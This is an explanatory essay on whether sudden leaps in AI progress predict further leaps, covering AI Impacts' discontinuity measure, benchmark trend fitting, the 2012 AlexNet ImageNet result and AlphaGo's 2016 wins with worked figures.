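# Sudden leaps in deep learning and whether they foreshadow more

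## What counts as a leap, and what a leap could predict

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples by adjusting large networks of simple numerical units. People often tell its recent history through three events. In 2012 a deep learning program won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people used a capable language model for the first time. After each event, many researchers, forecasters and members of the public came to expect more like it. Judging whether they had good reason to takes a few forecasting tools.

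A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. In training, the computer feeds the network an example, such as a photograph or a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can learn to tell a cat from a dog without anyone writing down rules for doing so. Engineers can enlarge the same kind of network and train it on more data with more computing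 power, so progress can come from scale as well as from new ideas.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years can be compared, but they reveal little when every system fails or every system passes. The research institute Epoch AI models this mathematically in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it builds an index of mathematical ability. In its model, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If a is 1 and ability rises in four equal steps of two units, from four units below the difficulty to four units above, the chance of a correct answer goes from 2% to 12%, 50%,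 88% and 98%. The score rises most in the middle even though ability rises evenly. Partly to follow trends for longer than one benchmark allows, Epoch AI combined nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The size of a point on such an index still depends on the assumptions of the model behind it.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to dated results and extends it forward. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Epoch AI tested eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each one to the early data only, scored its predictions against the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was accuracy up to six months ahead. Even a curve that passes this test forecasts only the quantity it was fitted to. *The Most Important Charts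 in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, with OpenAI's records of real research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times as long.

### Measuring a discontinuity

A leap, in the loose sense that people use when they watch the news, is a result that looks far better than what came just before it. It may or may not break the trend. A leap that does break the trend is a discontinuity, and the research group AI Impacts worked out a way to measure one in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. The last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units. Progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units amounts to 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity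 is 95 years. In general:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction at the end, overdue progress that arrives all at once does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose the record had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800. This would look like a leap, but it amounts to 100 years of progress in 100 years, so the discontinuity is zero.

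AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. The size in years depends on how the researcher models past progress. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and uses the average rate over a period that the researcher picks by eye. If the old pace in the example were compound growth of a third of one percent a year, the climb from 600 to 800 would represent about 86 years of progress, and the discontinuity would shrink to 81. The choice of trend can make a much larger difference in real cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of warships in that period was closer to hyperbolic, and the same ship is only 11 or 13 years ahead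 of that curve.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation of it. Researchers have to judge this themselves, since no formula settles it. The label is useful because a point far above a line through sparse or noisy data may show only that the line was a poor guess.

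The ten-year threshold is very high for AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year for older models, which were not trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require one release to score 60 points above expectation. The total rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points. A release could therefore prove every forecast in the field wrong and still fall far short of what AI Impacts would record. This is a reason to consider a discontinuity's size in months or years, as well as whether it meets the threshold.

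### Four events that look alike

On the day of the announcement, several quite different events can produce the same headline. They have different implications for the years that follow.

The record of 800 might be a one-off jump in level, after which progress returns to 2 units a year. Five years later the record would stand at 810, and everything on the old schedule would arrive 95 years early. Progress may even be slower than usual for the next few years, because someone has already done the work that would otherwise have filled them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and according to Grace it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger on many measures.

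A change of rate is a lasting change in the speed of progress. If the 200 units in five years mark a new pace of 40 units a year, the record in another five years will be 1,000 rather than 810. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below some critical temperature, followed roughly this pattern. By AI Impacts' figures, the highest known critical temperature rose 0.41 kelvin a year for decades. Then in 1986 a ceramic unexpectedly superconducted at around 30 kelvin, a related material passed 90 the next year, and by 1988 the record was near 125. After a change of rate, more fast progress should follow soon, but there is no guarantee of how long the new pace will last. The record height for human structures took some seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Five pyramids then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nothing taller was built for nearly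 four thousand years.

The same event can bring both a jump and a faster trend. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the better of the two scored about 6.6 points above the previous best on Epoch AI's index. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, that is about thirteen months of progress in under three months, a discontinuity of ten or eleven months. The best score then rose at 14 points a year. On three of the four measures it examined, Epoch AI's statistical comparison also favoured a jump together with a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, a set of programming tasks with tight limits on attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

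A single data point cannot show whether progress jumped or its rate changed, and even several may not settle the question. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that scores for the models of the AI company Anthropic had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a one-time jump with one model, Mythos, and no change of rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In a comment the same month on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that the rate changed but suspects that Anthropic was going through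 the same acceleration OpenAI had in 2024, a year later. If so, the change is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole is about to speed up again. Outsiders have little evidence for checking these claims, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Progress can also speed up gradually, without a single break. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, so that each step comes a little faster than the last. Strictly, this involves no discontinuity, although people living through it might not notice the difference. Usage of the word "discontinuous" also varies, and the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* applies it to a sudden change in the rate of progress as well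 as in the level.

A smooth advance can also look like a leap when it crosses a threshold that people care about. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight at about four times the speed of the record liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. In a leap of this kind, the underlying progress has not sped up, and the leap is no reason to forecast that it will. It is more useful to track the underlying quantity, which can show in advance that another threshold will be crossed. OpenAI's own research work may provide an example. In *Research acceleration*, the company estimates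 that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If the rate keeps climbing, it will pass one half, and nothing else need be unusual about the month when it does.

Finally, an old ability may suddenly become visible. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun set an altitude record of about 25 miles, when the previous record that AI Impacts could find was about 1 mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building until Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. This can happen even more easily with software, because a company can keep a finished model private. The Indian Express noted that METR's report covered Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and that the public had not yet seen. A forecaster can correct for this by plotting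 the ability at the date it first existed, and the apparent leap may then disappear into the trend. More such surprises can follow only while developers still have abilities they haven't shown. However, the reaction to the unveiling could change the later rate of progress if it brings in money and people.

### The forecasting question

With these distinctions in hand, the question about leaps can be put exactly. Fix a field, a measure of progress, a size that counts as a leap and a span of years. Then compare

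P(leap in the next span | leap in the last span) with P(leap in the next span | no leap in the last span)

where the bar means "given". Is the left-hand probability higher, and by how much? Suppose, with invented numbers, that fields which have just had a leap see another within three years 15% of the time, while fields without a recent leap see one 10% of the time. The recent leap then adds five percentage points. If both figures were 15%, leaps would be fairly common and a recent one would be worthless as a predictor. Listing famous leaps that followed other famous leaps cannot tell these situations apart, because such a list leaves out the right-hand side. AI Impacts set out to learn, among other things, whether past discontinuities on a measure make further ones more likely. Its researchers chose trends that looked jumpy, so the raw frequency of discontinuities in their collection is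 at best a loose upper bound on the frequency elsewhere.

The left-hand probability could be higher for two reasons. A leap may help cause the next, as when the discovery of a ceramic superconductor in 1986 led physicists to search similar materials. Or it may have no effect on later leaps and only be evidence that progress in the field comes in leaps. The left-hand probability could also be lower, if the leap has used up gains that would otherwise have come later.

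"Another leap" is a different prediction from "continued fast progress", though the two are easy to confuse in the running example. Suppose the record rises from 800 to 1,000 over the following five years. Someone who had already redrawn the trend at 40 units a year would consider this exactly on trend. AI Impacts, however, starts a new trend only after two discontinuities in a row. If the series had begun at 400 a century before the 600, its average rate after the first jump would be just under 4 units a year, and AI Impacts would count the rise to 1,000 as a second discontinuity, of about 47 years. The second great pyramid, at Meidum, is a historical example. It counts as a large discontinuity, but Grace declined to call it robust because after the first pyramid nobody could say what the trend was.

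Evidence for one prediction can therefore be mistaken for evidence for the other. To test whether leaps make further leaps more likely, one has to compare how often they follow other leaps with how often they follow quiet periods, measured against a trend that already accounts for any change of pace. To test whether fast progress will continue, one has to compare the slopes before and after a leap and see how long new slopes usually last. Forecasters can change their predictions substantially because of slopes alone. After METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecaster among them who expected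 it soonest had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

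## 2012: the ImageNet result and the researchers it convinced

The first of the three events took place in an academic contest whose organisers published every team's score, so anyone can check how far the result broke the trend. The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 categories. ImageNet's creators gathered the photographs from the web and paid large numbers of online workers to check the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules of the contest, which was held every year from 2010. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories, then ran it on at least 100,000 new ones whose labels the organisers had withheld. The program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs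 for which none of the five was right. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of about 99.5%.

A team led by NEC Labs won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and a Xerox team won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both relied on features designed by hand, which are numerical summaries of parts of an image. One popular kind divides a patch into blocks and measures how strongly the edges in each block run in each direction. The programs combined many of these summaries into one long list of numbers for the whole photograph. Only the last stage, which sorted these lists into categories, learned from the labels.

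In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a deep network now called AlexNet, after its lead designer, Alex Krizhevsky. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that a single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet reduced it to 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. For comparisons between years, 16.4% is the fairer figure because those five networks trained only on the data the contest provided.

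### How the network worked

AlexNet took in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. It had eight layers of weights, and the first five were convolutional. A convolutional layer contains a set of small filters, each of which is a grid of weights. The computer lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it, and adds up the results. The total is high if that part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. The computer then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has a map of where the pattern occurs. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. After training, some responded to edges at a particular angle and others to blobs of colour. The second layer applied its own filters to these maps, so it could respond to combinations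 of edges, and the later layers built on it in the same way. At three points, a "pooling" step shrank the maps by keeping only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers connected every unit to every unit in the layer before, and turned the maps into scores for the categories.

Convolution reduces the number of weights a network needs because it applies the same filters across the whole image. AlexNet's first layer needed about 35,000 weights. Connecting the same image directly to 4,096 units, the size of AlexNet's later layers, would have taken more than 600 million, ten times as many as the entire network had. Convolution also builds in the mostly correct assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

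In earlier networks, the fixed curve through which each unit passes its sum generally flattened out at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight slightly has almost no effect on the output, so training slows down. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

f(x) = max(0, x)

On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% error on its training images six times faster than an equivalent network with the older curve. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

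A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training images without learning much that applies to new ones. Dropout was one of the team's remedies. Each time the computer shows the network a training image, it switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half. A unit then can't depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, and has to learn something useful on its own. For the final test, the computer switches all the units back on and halves their outputs. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, measured the effect on a similar network. Dropout reduced the share of images for which the network's single best guess was wrong from 48.6% to 42.4%. The AlexNet team also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and report that they would otherwise have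 had to use a much smaller network.

Graphics cards, or GPUs, perform many simple calculations at once, which suits the repetitive arithmetic of a neural network. A single card's three gigabytes of memory limited the size of the network it could train, so the team split AlexNet across two cards that exchanged results only at certain layers. This reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

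### What was already in place

Most of these components were older than the contest result. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recount in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that Yann LeCun and his collaborators had shown how to train convolutional networks effectively. Researchers used these networks heavily in the 1990s, then largely abandoned them for a rival technique.

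Graphics cards had already revived convolutional networks on smaller problems. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported that convolutional networks trained on GPUs had achieved the best published results on three benchmarks, including an error rate of 0.35% on handwritten digits. Later that year the group's networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) calls their performance superhuman; the organisers had put human error at 1.19%. Schmidhuber belonged to the group and had an interest in it being credited as first, but he also writes that such networks were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", since they combined earlier techniques.

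Even on ImageNet itself, there was a warning before AlexNet. In July 2012, Hinton and colleagues published their dropout result, which cut the lowest published error rate for a single guess on the 2010 contest's images from 45.7% to 42.4%. AlexNet later reached 37.5% on the same images.

The 2011 networks had not been demonstrated on a large and varied set of photographs. In an epilogue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and call the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". So part of the leap in 2012 was earlier progress becoming visible, because the contest showed that a known method had become much better than its reputation. If the leap had been nothing more than that, progress could well have returned to its old pace afterwards.

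### How many years ahead

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's discontinuity in years. It uses the lowest error rate achieved each year without extra training data: 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%. These match the results Russakovsky and colleagues list.

The raw error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet then cut it by another 9.4 points in 2012, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of that trend.

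However, the raw error rate may be the wrong scale. AI Impacts points out that reducing the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. A logarithmic scale accounts for this by treating every halving of the error as an equal step. The reciprocal of the error, which is the number of images a program labels per mistake, gives even more weight to improvements at low error rates. The 2010 winner labelled 3.55 images per mistake, the 2011 winner 3.88, and AlexNet 6.10.

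| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm | 0.13 halvings | 0.65 halvings | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal | 0.33 images per mistake | 2.22 images per mistake | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Rounded, these are AI Impacts' figures of 3, 4 and 6 years. All of them fall short of its ten-year threshold.

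The baseline is weak because it rests on one step of progress between two contests, and a line through two points fits perfectly whatever the real trend was. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also changed the contest's categories. In 2011 they replaced 321 of the 1,000, including some, such as "New Zealand beach", in which the object's location was hard to mark. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. The size of the small gain in 2011 could therefore partly reflect a change in how hard the categories were.

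Scoring every method on the 2010 images, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did, removes this problem. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best method published in 2011 had 25.7%, and a single AlexNet had 17.0%. By the same arithmetic, AlexNet was about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years ahead on the three scales.

A different but defensible baseline gives much larger numbers. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so hand-designed features may have nearly stopped improving. If their real pace was the 2 points between the 2010 winner and the 2012 runner-up, spread over two years, AlexNet would be almost 10 years ahead on the raw error, 13 on the logarithm and 17 on the reciprocal. AI Impacts would not calculate it this way, because it compares each new record with the previous one. Still, the estimate depends heavily on one year's slow progress.

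AlexNet's lead held up when Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times. With 99.9% confidence, they found that its error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's was between 25.7% and 26.7%. AlexNet was a leap, and probably a discontinuity of at least a couple of years, but the earlier trend is too unclear to call the discontinuity robust.

### A single jump or a faster rate

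The contests that followed are more informative than the two before. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
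| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet marks a change in the rate of progress, although the earlier rate rests on only one interval. If the winning error had gone back to falling by 9% a year after 2012, it would have been about 12.6% in 2015. If it had kept falling by 36% a year, as it did in 2012, it would have been 4.2%. The actual figure was 3.57%, much closer to the second projection. 2012 did not have the largest proportional reduction of the series. It did have the largest drop in percentage points, but the error still fell by an average of 4.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 2.4 before AlexNet.

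The new rate lasted for three more contests on this measure. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error of 2.25% for 2017, which works out to a reduction of about 21% a year since 2015. The organisers then retired the classification contest because there was so little left to improve.

AlexNet seems to have helped cause the gains that followed. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered. The experiments in the AlexNet paper had all suggested that results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. But the contest's own training set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014 while the winning error more than halved, so better designs must have mattered a great deal too. Kaiming He and colleagues later found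 a way to train much deeper networks. Their ResNet had up to 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, yet needed less computation than a leading 2014 design with far fewer layers.

In late 2012, AlexNet was good evidence that image recognition would improve quickly, but much weaker evidence that another sudden leap would follow. Progress over the next three years stayed close to the pace AlexNet had set.

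The series also passed two human milestones in these years, which may have made it look more dramatic. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without special training tried the task, and the median score was 81%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that, although the best of the five, at 89%, still beat AlexNet. A trained annotator in Russakovsky and colleagues' study had an error rate of 5.1%, and programs beat this in 2015. These milestones are based on only six people, but the speed is still striking. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level and 3 more to pass the trained one.

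### Who changed their minds

Computer-vision researchers had been the hardest to persuade. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that at about the time of their victory, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers at the time believed people had to design such a system carefully by hand. This is the winners' account of their opponents, but Girshick and colleagues confirm that one contest did not end the argument. Participants at the contest's 2012 workshop "vigorously debated" what the result meant, mainly whether success at labelling whole photographs would carry over to object detection, in which a program has to find each object and mark its position.

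Girshick and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark on which progress had been slow from 2010 to 2012. Their program picked out about 2,000 regions of each image that might contain an object, ran a network of AlexNet's design on each region, and passed the results to simple classifiers. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled images to train such a large network from scratch, so they trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it to the new task. The standard score for detection runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Their program scored 53.7. The best previous entry on the leaderboard had scored 40.4, and an earlier system that chose regions the same way but used hand-designed features had scored 35.1.

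The second gain was a better reason to change one's mind than the contest alone, because it made it unlikely that the first had come from some peculiarity of one benchmark. Researchers seem to have changed their minds at a reasonable pace as the evidence came in. The winner of ImageNet's 2013 detection contest still relied on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. By 2014, all the top contestants in every part of the competition relied heavily on convolutional networks.

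Companies also adopted deep networks. In their epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues name Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the many that had come to use them widely. The list of ImageNet competition winners fits this account, with Google first in 2014 and Microsoft first in 2015. Adoption is evidence that these companies thought the method worked, but it doesn't show whether they expected more leaps of the same size, since the method would have been worth adopting even if it had only kept its lead over hand-designed features.

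The press noticed within weeks, and on 23 November 2012 the New York Times ran John Markoff's article "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs" on its front page. The article cited LeCun and also named Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. The three had organised a summer school on deep learning at the institute that year.

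It is less clear whether the wider public noticed. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They collected over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to judge each one for its relevance to AI, its optimism or pessimism, and any specific hopes and fears. The share of each year's articles that discussed AI fell with the slump in the field that began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009.

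The rise began about three years before AlexNet, so AlexNet can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks in language and perception and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term future. The tone hardly changed, with optimistic articles outnumbering pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level, but the whole collection contains only 231 such mentions.

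In the late 1990s, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, chess became one of the subjects most closely associated with AI in the newspaper. The subjects for 2010 to 2015 include "computer vision", alongside driverless vehicles, start-ups and doomsday, so the ImageNet result may have had some effect on coverage. AlexNet could also have added to a rise that was already under way, and yearly totals cannot rule this out. A newspaper is also an imperfect guide to what its readers think. Fast and Horvitz checked one finding, the growing fear of losing control, against posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar trend. They did not test whether interest in AI jumped after the contest.

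## 2016: AlphaGo and the claim that it came ten years early

AlphaGo applied convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest, to the board game Go. When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that the program had beaten a professional player, its researchers wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. They also published ratings for many versions of the program, so readers can check how early it really came.

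### Why Go resisted search

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Chess programs had beaten the best humans through search, in which the computer tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. A game with b legal moves per turn and d turns has about bᵈ possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives roughly 10¹²⁴ sequences. For Go, it puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰.

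No computer can search all the possibilities in either game, so a chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the position it reaches. According to WIRED's *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win* (2014), this is fairly easy in chess, where a player missing a knight is generally behind. Go has no such simple sign. An expert can see that a large territory is vulnerable, but programmers had no good way to turn that judgement into numbers. A program first beat an absolute beginner in 1968, but for the next four decades programs could not beat accomplished amateurs.

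Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, got around the problem. To judge a position, the computer finishes the game many times using fast, partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. These trial games are called rollouts. The computer keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and runs more rollouts on those that have done well. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had done little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but the new method could make use of them.

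Go servers rank strong amateurs in dan, with higher numbers for better players. On the server KGS, the program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, as the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recorded. By 2015 Zen and its rival Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan. Crazy Stone had beaten a top-ranked professional in 2013 with a head start of four stones, but no program had beaten any professional on equal terms.

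### Two networks and a tree

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can focus on a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can evaluate it without playing out the rest of the game.

DeepMind trained the networks in three stages. First, a 13-layer policy network learned to predict human moves from nearly 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 KGS games between strong players. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. Next, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the computer adjusted the weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns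 from the results of its own actions. Without any search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions. The researchers took each position from a different game because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result. When they had earlier trained the network on whole games, it memorised the results.

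During a match, AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, always choosing the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) ÷ (1 + N(a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term steers the search towards moves a human expert might play, then shrinks as the search explores them. At the end of the branch, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout, and uses that average to update Q for every move along the path. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most.

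### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games, which were played with less time per move. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* notes that Fan was not among the world's top 300 players, and that Lee Sedol expected, after studying the published games, to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won their match 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

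Lee's confidence looks less foolish in terms of Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Just before the match, Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500 in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. DeepMind later rated the October version of AlphaGo at 3,144, which means it would win about one game in nine against him. It rated the March version at 3,739, enough to win about four in five. Lee had judged the October version fairly accurately, but he played the much stronger March version.

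An improved version of AlphaGo called Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) uses 2017 as the date when programs passed the best human and estimates that they took more than 30 years to get there from beginner level.

All these versions had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. In each position the program runs a tree search, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network gave on its own. It plays the game out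 this way and records the winner, z. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π·log p

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network a better example to copy.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days and beat Master 89–11. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes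 the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took this to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than programs that rely on human expertise.

### Was it ten years early?

The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early compares it with what people expected, not with the trend. DeepMind's paper cites three publications for the claim. Two are surveys from 2000 and 2002, which predate Monte Carlo tree search. The third is a 2014 WIRED article in which Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, expected a program this strong to take about another ten years. Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, so his estimate deserves some weight. But Martin Müller, who wrote the 2002 survey, also co-wrote *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), whose subtitle raised the possibility that randomised search would finally master the game.

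Other people had expected it sooner. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, but in early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on game-playing programs, who predicted it would take at most five years. A contributor to the 2011 thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, on a Go players' forum, guessed that programs would pass humans in "maybe 10 years". Another, in the later thread *Provocative Question*, thought top professional level was at least five years away.

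In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the stronger claim that the Fan Hui result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed this claim to DeepMind's researchers, but they had written only about what people believed.

Brundage found one forecast that had extrapolated from past progress. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted that programs would pass humans in four years. By Brundage's reckoning, AlphaGo did so one year later than Yamashita predicted. As a rough illustration of such a forecast, the program Zen gained 4 dan in three years and stood at 5 dan in 2012, so at the same rate it would reach 9 dan in 2015. The conversion that computer-go.info uses treats 9 dan as equal to a top professional, although its author warns that rating systems differ considerably.

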